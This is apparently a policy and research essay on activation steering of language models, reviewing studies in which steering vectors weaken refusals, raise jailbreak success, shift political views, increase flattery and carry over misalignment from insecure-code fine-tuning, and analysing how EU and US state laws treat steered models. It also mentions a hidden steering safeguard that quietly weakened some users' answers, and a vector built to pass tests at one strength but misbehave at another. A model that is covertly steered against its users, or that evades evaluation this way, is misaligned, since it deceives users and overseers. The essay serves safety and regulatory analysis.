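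The results in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) are also difficult to explain by overlap alone. If overlap were the whole explanation, reversing a harmful vector should make the model safer, because it reverses the sign of the overlap. This roughly happened in two Qwen models, but in Llama 3.1 8B, steering in either direction did harm. Under one attack, the success rate rose by an average of 30 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 24 points at −1.5. The measure that Li and colleagues used would have missed this, because it subtracts one end of the range from the other and would have recorded an increase of only 2 points per unit of strength.

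Li and colleagues also removed the overlap from their vectors, which should have eliminated the damage if the overlap was the cause. In the five larger models, the average change in the attack success rate shrank by only 15 to 25 per cent. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions and that later layers can rebuild the removed part. The overlap seems to mark a larger disturbance. A developer could sensibly use it to reject bad vectors early or to decide which to test first, but not to exempt a vector from testing.

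### Side effects beyond refusal

Most of this research counts refusals, which are easy to measure. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured a wider range of behaviors. It steered three small models to reduce bias, reduce hallucination (made-up statements), or make them answer harmful requests, then used 17 datasets to test behaviors it had not targeted, from reasoning to political views.

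Reasoning barely changed. Social behaviour, including flattery and needlessly prolonging a conversation, worsened most, by 76 per cent on one measure. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political views to the left and Llama's to the right. A developer trying to make a model more accurate would be unlikely to test for such a shift, and could not have learned its direction from someone else's model.

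Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which should limit side effects. But when they used it against one form of hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, the model became partly willing to answer harmful requests and far more biased. A rule that exempted conditional steering from new safety evaluations because it is narrower would have exempted this case.

The origin of a vector also matters. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from models fine-tuned in this way and added them to the original models. With a vector derived from insecure code, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers to 23 per cent of the requests in one test set and 35 per cent in another, up from zero in both. The fine-tuned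 model gave such answers to 20 and 29 per cent. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect.

These vectors were not benign, so we can learn little from the experiment about ordinary steering for style or format. It does show that a vector can carry the effects of bad training over to a model that never had that training. A company that extracts a vector from a fine-tuned model, as Kunda and colleagues proposed, should therefore examine the training data as well as the vector. "Misalignment" may be too broad a term for this result, since both test sets consist of harmful requests. Earlier work used the term for a wider change, in which models gave alarming answers to open-ended questions about power or society.

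### Strength and combination

A developer who has tested a vector at one strength may later want to use another, and the plug-ins described earlier let a host change the strength for each request. The evidence suggests that results at one strength don't carry over well to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and Kasneci found that steering raised the success rate of plain harmful requests by 0.4 points at a strength of 0.5, by 8 points at 1, and by 24 points at 1.5. A proportional estimate from the 0.5 result would have been a rise of 1.2 points at 1.5, a twentieth of the actual rise.

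Testing only the highest strength can also miss harmful behaviour. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength of their insecure-code vector, the share of coherent harmful answers was 0.3 per cent at a strength of 1, 37 per cent at 2.5, and zero at 5, where only 4 of the model's 313 replies were coherent enough to count. Testing only at 1 and 5 would have found almost no harmful answers. A developer who wants advance permission for a range of strengths, as a predetermined change plan might allow, therefore has to test points inside the range.

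Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, made a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write in a negative tone. Changing the vector's strength therefore changes which behaviour it produces, rather than how much of it. Hewitt also made two vectors that each steer well for their own task but, when added together, steer for a third task unrelated to either.

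Hewitt trained the vectors to have these properties, and nobody has shown that vectors made in the ordinary way acquire them by accident. He accepts that ordinary steering often works well and that some directions may behave in a simple, proportional way, but he argues that nobody should rely on this. He also answers the objection that vectors trained for the purpose are unnatural, saying that averages of activations are odd objects too and that trained vectors steer better. The objection matters less to a regulator, because companies can deploy trained vectors as easily as averaged ones. A dishonest company could submit a vector that behaves well at the declared strength, then use it at a different strength.

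Testing vectors one at a time is therefore not enough when a system applies several at once. Suppose a host offers ten vectors, each of which passed its tests alone. They form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. If each vector can be off or at one of three strengths, there are more than a million ways to steer the model (4¹⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575), which is too many to test. The host can test the combinations it deploys and stop customers from choosing others, or it can accept that most of what its customers run is untested.

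### Vectors that do less harm

Steering can also make a model safer. Li and colleagues recorded a 50-point fall in attack success rate, almost as large as their biggest rise. But such gains often have a drawback. For example, the vector against LGBTQ rights made models refuse more harmful requests, but also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless ones. Attack success rate doesn't measure this drawback, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of 0%.

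Xiong and colleagues reduced the damage by making a new compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions with complying answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals. On plain requests, Llama 3's attack success rate was 5 per cent with the new vector, compared with 4 per cent unsteered and 36 per cent with the original vector in the same set of runs. Under attack, the rate was 76 per cent with the new vector, 73 per cent unsteered and 93 per cent with the original. The model refused 1 per cent of harmless requests with the new vector, 2 per cent unsteered and 0 per cent with the original.

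Li and Kasneci went further and repaired finished vectors. They assumed that part of each vector does the damage and that the developer can do without it. Since the known refusal direction had proved a poor guide to that part, they let an optimisation procedure search for a better one. It looks for a direction r of length 1 and removes it from the steering vector:

repaired vector = v − (v · r) r

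It then scales the result back to the original length. The procedure chooses r so that the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered model. The intended behaviour must stay nearly the same, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. The table shows attack success rates at a strength of 1, averaged over three vectors and seven test conditions.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
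|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88 to 113 per cent of the intended effect, depending on the model. The tests also covered three kinds of attack not used in the repair procedure, and three times the strength used to train two of the models. In every combination of model, strength and attack, the attack success rate was at most 5 points higher than the unsteered model's, and often it was lower. False refusals of borderline but harmless questions rose by at most 3.2 points.

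These results weaken the case for treating all steering as dangerous, but only testing can show whether a repair worked, because a repaired vector looks no different from a faulty one. Each vector also needs its own repair. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for three vectors and applied the average to a fourth, the attack success rate still rose by 4.7 points, down from 10.6. A full repair takes 90 minutes to two hours on a single high-end processor and requires access to the weights and a few thousand prompts. A developer or hosting company can manage this, but a customer who can only set a vector through an API can't.

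### How far the findings reach

Nearly all these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and most of the others from 2024. Only Cao and colleagues tested the newest, Qwen3.5-27B, and their vectors were not benign. None of the studies steered a leading commercial model. They also tested models without the filters that companies such as Anthropic put around a product. Those filters would block some harmful requests even if the vector weakened the model's refusals.

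Larger models may not do better. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, Li and colleagues found that in larger models the attack success rate depended more steeply on the overlap and steering tended to change it more, even though these models were safer to begin with. Cao and colleagues also saw more harmful answers from the 9B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5 than from the 4B version. We can't infer much from either trend about models many times larger with different safety training.

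The developers of those models could find out, since they have the weights and already run the tests. Until they publish the results, experiments on open models can't establish how much damage a given vector does to a commercial product. The experiments do give developers good reason not to assume the damage is zero, and because the results vary between models, a test on one is a poor substitute for a test on another.

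## The EU AI Act: when a changed model or system counts as new

Under the EU's AI Act, someone who changes an AI product can take on the duties of the company that first sold it, including safety testing. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as Claude or Llama, can do many different tasks. A system is a finished product built around a model, such as a program that sorts job applications. For models, the European Commission looks mainly at how much computing power the change used, and steering uses almost none. For systems, the test is based on the change's effect. Steering can easily meet this test, but the test applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

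### Changing someone else's model

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could do damage across the EU, as models "with systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

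The Act does not specify when a company that changes another company's model becomes a provider itself. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the change took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it use a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

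The guidelines do not bind anyone, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its FAQ page states the rule more firmly, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third compute threshold. Two law firms treat the threshold as less decisive. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), compute is not the only criterion that could make a change significant. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the threshold a rule of thumb and treats significant change as the real test. The wording of the guidelines supports the law firms, but the FAQ is probably the better guide to what the Commission will enforce.

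### The compute needed for a steering vector

For large language models, the Commission accepts a standard estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 covers a forward pass, in which the model processes the text, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. To make a steering vector by averaging activations, a developer needs only the forward pass, which accounts for about a third of the total, or 2 × P × D.

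Take a model with 70 billion weights and a vector made from 400 pairs of prompts, each prompt 200 tokens long. That is 400 × 2 × 200 = 160,000 tokens, and the compute is

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 160,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations

The table compares this with the threshold in three situations. In the first, the modifier knows that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Threshold | How many times the vector's compute |
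|---|---|---|
| Trained on 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 94 million |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 150 million |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.5 million |

A developer would have to average about 60 billion pairs of prompts to reach the highest of these thresholds. More elaborate methods also fall far below the thresholds. The repair procedure of Li and Kasneci takes up to two hours on one high-end processor. If that processor is an H100 chip running at the speed the Commission assumes in its examples, two hours of repair uses about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/9,000 of the lowest threshold.

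It is doubtful whether any of this counts as "training compute". For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Steering at inference updates no parameters, so its total is zero. If the developer writes the same vector into the model's bias, a parameter changes, and the 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations arguably count. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That could include the compute used for a vector that makes answers more accurate, but perhaps not for one that makes the model more willing to answer, since willingness is not obviously a capability. The totals are too small for these distinctions to affect the result.

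The Commission chose compute because it expected people to modify models by training them on more data, and compute is a reasonable measure of that kind of change. It defends the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. But the experiments with random and harmless-looking vectors suggest that the provider can't foresee the effects of many steering vectors either.

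Without the compute indicator, a steering vector would have to qualify as a significant change by itself, and even a harmful one may not. The compliance vector of Xiong and colleagues badly weakened the refusals of Llama 3 8B, but it was not meant to make the model more capable or more general, and a model of that size is far below the systemic-risk threshold, so the Commission would have little basis for calling the change significant. The case for calling it significant would be stronger if a hosting company did the same to a very large open model, where weaker refusals could increase a systemic risk.

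That company would then have to notify the Commission and meet the evaluation and risk duties for models with systemic risk, although it could limit its documentation to the modification. The guidelines include no lighter duty, such as repeating the tests of harmful requests, for someone who makes a change that takes little compute but has uncertain effects. This helps explain why the Commission set the threshold so high, since a lower one would have imposed the same duties on many small companies.

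The guidelines are also unclear about customers who steer a model through an API. In a footnote on fine-tuning through an API, the Commission notes that who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights. By that reasoning, a host that lets customers supply steering vectors might be responsible for every vector they supply.

### A study that excludes steering

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published a study by outside experts on when a modified model should count as new. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the model's behaviour before and after the change. It offers two ways to measure the difference and leaves it to policymakers to decide how large a difference makes a model new.

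The measure they prefer uses capability profiles. A tester rates each version of the model in four broad areas of ability, based on how difficult a task it can handle, and adds up the differences:

distance = |difference in area 1| + … + |difference in area 4|

If the original model scored (3.2, 2.8, 4.0, 3.5) and the changed one (3.1, 2.8, 3.8, 3.5), the distance would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose a sum rather than the largest single difference to keep track of successive changes. If two updates each lower the same ability by 0.2, the total is 0.4.

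The other measure is CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which compares the answers of two models to the same multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each version gets 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions right, always with full confidence, and the two choose the same option 90 per cent of the time. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the questions and would share a wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 1.3 per cent. Together these give an expected agreement of 65.3 per cent, so the score is (0.9 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. Unrelated models score 0, and identical, fully confident ones score 1. For less confident models, the observed agreement is the average chance that they would pick the same option. An unsure model can therefore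 score well below 1 even against itself, and a regulator would have to allow for that in setting a threshold.

Both measures would work on a steered model, since a tester could run the same questions with and without the steering vector. But Pacchiardi and colleagues list "model steering from activations" among techniques that do not directly modify the model, along with better prompts and tool use. They class it as a sampling method, although steering takes effect before the model picks a token.

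This doesn't fit well with the rest of the study. Pacchiardi and colleagues start from the idea that behaviour matters more than mechanism, and they accept that a developer could replace much of a model's machinery without creating a new model if its behaviour stayed the same. Steering is the opposite case, because the file stays the same and the behaviour changes. They also argue that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations does not adapt the model, as it only changes the input. Steering leaves the input alone and changes what the model computes from it. Their treatment of similar techniques is also inconsistent:

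| Change | Does it alter the original weights? | Classification in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | No | Does not modify the model |
| Steering from activations | No | Does not modify the model |
| Prefix tuning, which inserts trained vectors at chosen layers | No | Fine-tuning |
| BitFit, which trains only the biases | Yes | Fine-tuning |
| Quantisation | Yes | Modifies the model |

Prefix tuning is closely related to steering, and BitFit changes the same parameters that a developer would edit to build a constant steering vector into the model file. Both methods involve training, which a steering vector computed by averaging does not. But developers also train some steering vectors, and the study makes no exception for those.

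Pacchiardi and colleagues say they did not try to settle how far a test should cover the parts of a system around the model. A regulator who included steering would soon have to decide whether to include prompts and tools too. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

Including steering would not be enough to catch the harm found in experiments, because the preferred measure covers only abilities. The models that Goyal and Daumé steered became easier to attack, but their capability profiles would hardly have changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities (what it tends to do) may change, and its risk with them, while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave that for future work. CAPA could be used to look for narrower changes, but it relies on multiple-choice questions, which are a poor way to test whether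 a model refuses to help with an attack.

They also describe how a regulator could find less demanding substitutes for full comparisons. The regulator would take one method of changing models, vary its settings across several models, measure how behaviour changes, and set a threshold only if some setting predicts the change well. For steering, strength is an obvious setting to test. The insecure-code vector did the most harm at a middle strength, which suggests that a simple upper limit on strength would fail this check.

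### When the original developer adds the steering

The one-third rule does not apply when a company changes its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, confirms that such changes never produce a new model, before or after release. Anthropic could therefore steer Claude heavily, or retrain it, without having to register it as new.

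The provider of a model with systemic risk must instead assess the risks continuously and keep the documentation up to date. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to do this, and a company can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories promise a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and again when certain conditions for updating their report on the model are met. They need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

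Between full assessments, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which need not meet the code's full standards. Each company chooses and must justify the trigger points for these evaluations. The code suggests basing them on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute, or what the model can do in its surroundings. A new steering vector doesn't clearly fall under any of these. A company could make new vectors a trigger, but if it tested only every few months, a vector might be in use for most of that time before anyone tested it.

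Other parts of the chapter cover steering better. Signatories recognise that a risk assessment should take account of the system architecture and the software around the model, as far as these are foreseeable, because they can affect how well safeguards work. Signatories must also review their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it no longer works. Examples of such grounds include a material change in a model's propensities and a safeguard that has become materially less effective. A steering vector that weakened refusals could cause both. But a company may have no grounds to suspect the change until it has tested the vector, including under attack.

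The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 was part of the product at launch, so under the code, the full assessment before release should have covered it, at least where it could affect systemic risks. Weaker advice to AI researchers is probably not a systemic risk, but side effects on refusals or honesty could be relevant to one. The code would not have required Anthropic to tell the customers whose answers the safeguard weakened, because the code's purpose is to control systemic risk.

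The code also has lighter requirements for models that count as "similarly safe or safer". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* mentions one, an exemption from publishing summaries of the safety framework and the model report. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the category its own heading in a template for companies that follow the code. A steered version of a model that has already passed its tests seems a natural candidate for this category, but the company would also need to test it under attack, because Goyal and Daumé's steered Gemma looked safer than it was when tested only with plain requests.

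### Changing a high-risk system

The rules for high-risk systems contain no compute threshold and don't depend on whether the weights change. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as machinery. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

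A high-risk AI system that undergoes a substantial modification counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

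Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and later adds a steering vector that makes the program write its results in JSON so that other software can read them. The program's purpose is the same, so the legal question is whether the vector affects compliance. It might, if the vector changed how the program ranks applicants from different groups. Siu and colleagues found that steering increased bias as a side effect, so the company could not safely assume that a vector meant to change the format would leave the rankings unchanged.

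The Act is inconsistent about how certain the effect must be. Article 3(23) requires that the change actually affect compliance, while Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Almost any untested steering vector would count under the recital. Under the article, the company would first have to test the vector to find out whether it needed a new assessment. The article carries more legal weight, but the company has to do some testing under either standard.

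A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning the change in advance. Article 43(4) expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined the changes beforehand and documented them in the first assessment. That provision does not quite cover a fixed steering vector, which doesn't learn, but Article 3(23) has much the same effect because it limits substantial modifications to changes "not foreseen or planned" in the first assessment. The provider could therefore list vectors and strengths in that assessment and switch between them later.

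Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can set reliable limits in advance on how learning will change a model, because the effect depends on data that nobody has seen yet. With steering, the provider already has the vector and can test it at several strengths before the system goes on sale, so limits are easier to set. A plan that allowed any vector made by a certain method would have the same problem as learning, because it could include vectors that nobody has made or tested yet.

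### Changes to settings and safeguards

The definition leaves a lot of room for argument about whether it covers ordinary updates. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by Daniel Schnurr, examines several cases. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

One of Schnurr's cases is close to steering. A retailer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants, and its HR department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through an interface provided by the vendor. The code and training data stay the same, but the system's risks may change. Schnurr uses this as an example of a case the law leaves unclear. A steering control in the same interface would be at least as hard to judge, because HR staff could see the effect of a new cut-off but not that of a steering vector.

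Schnurr suggests that the Commission sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the rest of the system, the safeguards or human supervision. His examples include fine-tuning for the model, revised system prompts for the system, and altered filters or safety thresholds for the safeguards. He does not mention steering, which could belong in any of these three technical groups. A steering vector that makes a model write JSON resembles a system prompt, while the one Anthropic may have used in June was a safeguard. A legal test based on these groups would therefore lead to disputes over where a vector belongs. His proposed criteria avoid this problem because they depend on whether a change creates new risks or significantly affects performance, bias, robustness or interpretability.

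He also recommends published lists of changes that do and don't count, like those in EU guidance on medical device software. He points to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under that draft, a software update is more likely to be substantial if it enables new kinds of attack or makes known risks more likely. Applying this criterion to steering would mean testing steered models with attack prompts, which most studies of steering have not done.

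A company may not need to test much, because the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, allows it to skip tests of anything the modification doesn't affect. For steering, how much it can skip depends on how sure it can be about what the vector doesn't affect. A company that retested only the trait it meant to change would miss side effects like those Siu and colleagues found.

If a customer or another outside party makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified system and must arrange the assessment. The original provider must then supply information and technical access. According to CERRE, however, the Act does not appear to require the modifier to tell the original provider about the change, and it contains little on how companies along the chain should notify each other.

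That could cause problems when the steering happens upstream. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses the estimate to set its alarms. An update to the first system, made under an approved plan, can make the alarms less reliable even though the second system has not changed. Similarly, if the developer of a commercial model adds hidden steering, a recruitment tool built on that model may rank people differently, and the tool's provider may not know there is anything to reassess.

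Schnurr warns against reading "substantial modification" broadly, because companies might stop improving their systems to avoid new assessments. He suggests periodically checking the combined effect of small updates so that they don't add up to a large one. Such checks would suit steering, because vectors that are harmless separately may cause harm in combination. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series. All three would gain from a narrow reading, but the concern about discouraging improvements is reasonable.

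General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside these rules because they have no single intended purpose and no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. Someone who turns one into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, whether or not they steer it. A company that steers an ordinary chatbot but didn't develop the model usually won't need a new conformity assessment or take on the duties of a model provider.

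### Dates and missing guidance

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines |
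| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models placed on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as machinery |

Anthropic introduced and withdrew its hidden safeguard in June 2026, when the duties for models already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. For high-risk systems, the definition of substantial modification will have little practical effect before December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that systems already on the market by the new dates have a grace period. They lose it if their design later changes significantly, so providers of older systems will also need to know whether steering counts as such a change.

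The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation when CERRE published its paper in June 2026. On 19 May, the Commission released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (July 2026) lists forthcoming guidelines on risk management and quality management. A company that wants to steer a high-risk system without a new assessment would gain most from a worked example in the guidelines on substantial modification, specifying a steering vector, a range of steering strengths and the tests the Commission would accept.

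## American state laws and the developers' own safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and none of them has a rule like the EU's one-third rule. In all three states, a developer that releases a "substantially modified" version of a model must publish a new report on it. None of the laws defines that phrase, but the largest developers have to explain how they apply it. Whether steering leads to new tests therefore depends mostly on documents the companies write themselves.

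### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains all this information.

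A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A steering vector that weakened refusals could raise such a risk, but one that shifted a model's political views or worsened its advice to AI researchers probably would not.

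SB 53 defines twelve terms, but not "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk, that explains how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but they don't need a framework, so no one has to explain what the phrase means for them. From 2027, a state department will recommend updates to three of the law's definitions each year, but it is not required to propose a definition for this phrase.

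California has defined a similar phrase elsewhere. The digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cites an older law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data before release and before each "substantial modification". The term covers any update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, and AB 2013 gives retraining and fine-tuning as examples. Many steering vectors would meet that definition. The definition doesn't govern SB 53, but it shows that the legislature could have defined the change by its effects there too.

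### Does steering modify a frontier model?

SB 53 can be interpreted in two ways. On the wider interpretation, steering can modify a model, because the law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A program that adds a vector to the activations is arguably part of such a system. The law also defines "model weight" separately, which suggests that the legislature would have written "weights" if it had meant only those.

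The narrower interpretation starts from the compute threshold. A developer counting towards 10²⁶ operations must include the compute used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to an earlier model. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed items. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both forms of training, so this interpretation would exclude averaging activations, which involves no training.

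However, the compute count only determines whether a model is a frontier model, not when a later version needs a report. Steering would hardly affect the count in any case. The vector in the earlier example, made for a model with 70 billion weights, took 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations to compute, about one part in 4.5 billion of the threshold. The wider interpretation therefore seems better, but it doesn't specify how much a model's behaviour must change before the modification is substantial.

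One duty in SB 53 does depend on the weights. A developer must report unauthorised access to the weights, or modification of them, if it results in death or injury. An intruder who wrote a steering vector into the model's bias would have modified the weights. If the intruder instead loaded the vector into the program that runs the model, the state would have to argue that this involved access to the weights, or rely on another kind of reportable incident, such as loss of control of the model.

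Even a substantial modification would not automatically require new safety tests. A large developer has to summarise the assessments it conducted under its own framework. If the framework doesn't call for new tests after steering, the developer could argue that summarising the earlier tests is enough.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every new steering vector under attack. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The watchdog could publicise its complaint, but only California's Attorney General can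 sue for a fine.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) largely copy California's wording, including the undefined phrase and the compute count.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
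| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Who decides what "substantially modified" means | Each large developer, in its framework | The same | The same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

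New York's version is slightly stricter about the framework, in which a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each item, including its test for a substantial modification. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. That office could probably specify which changes count as substantial, without a new law.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it when its information materially changes. The statement covers only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so steering a model would not require the developer to renew it.

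All three laws apply to whoever trained the model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in its guide to the RAISE Act, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A host that steers an open frontier model would therefore have no duty to test it or publish anything, however much the steering vector weakened the model's refusals. A customer who steers a model through an API would have no such duty either.

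In her memo on signing the RAISE Act, New York's governor did address incidents involving a model that "an unaffiliated third party" has modified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the memo, under which the original developer may describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports such an incident. That is sensible, since the developer may never have seen the steering vector, but it leaves the host, which has the vector, with no duty to report.

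### Would Illinois's audits catch steering?

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits under an AI law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require any.

An Illinois auditor must check whether a large developer has complied with the section of the law on frameworks and transparency reports. Compliance includes following its own framework and publishing a report for any substantially modified model. An auditor could therefore examine steering that the developer added between audits or had already removed. The developer must grant access to all the materials the auditor reasonably needs.

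The timing of the audits is less useful, because a change to a model doesn't bring the next audit forward. A vector added just after one audit could run for nearly a year before the next, and the company then has up to 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish it. Anthropic's hidden safeguard lasted two days. An auditor would depend on the company's records to learn that a vector used so briefly had existed, and SB 315 doesn't explicitly require the company to log its steering vectors, their strengths and the dates they were used.

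The audit also measures compliance rather than safety. Suppose a company's framework provides for new tests only when a model becomes more capable, and the company adds a vector that weakens refusals without running any tests. An auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its framework. SB 315 invites recommendations for improving a company's policies only where the auditor finds a material deviation from the law, and it doesn't require the auditor to test the model.

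### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic says in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that its Frontier Compliance Framework is the one SB 53 requires, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic's test for a substantial modification therefore belongs in the compliance framework, where failing to follow it could lead to a fine. Anthropic had also proposed a federal law requiring developers to update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", the same phrase that the states adopted.

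OpenAI has a similar division between two frameworks. It published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier model release.

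The table compares the events that lead to new work under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. These are company promises, but California could enforce at least some of OpenAI's because they are in its SB 53 framework.

| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes | A risk report on all public models every 3 to 6 months | A decision every 6 months on whether to update the report on its most capable models |
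| Capability rises | A separate analysis if a newly released model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | A new risk assessment and updated report if further training changes capabilities enough to undermine the old assessment |
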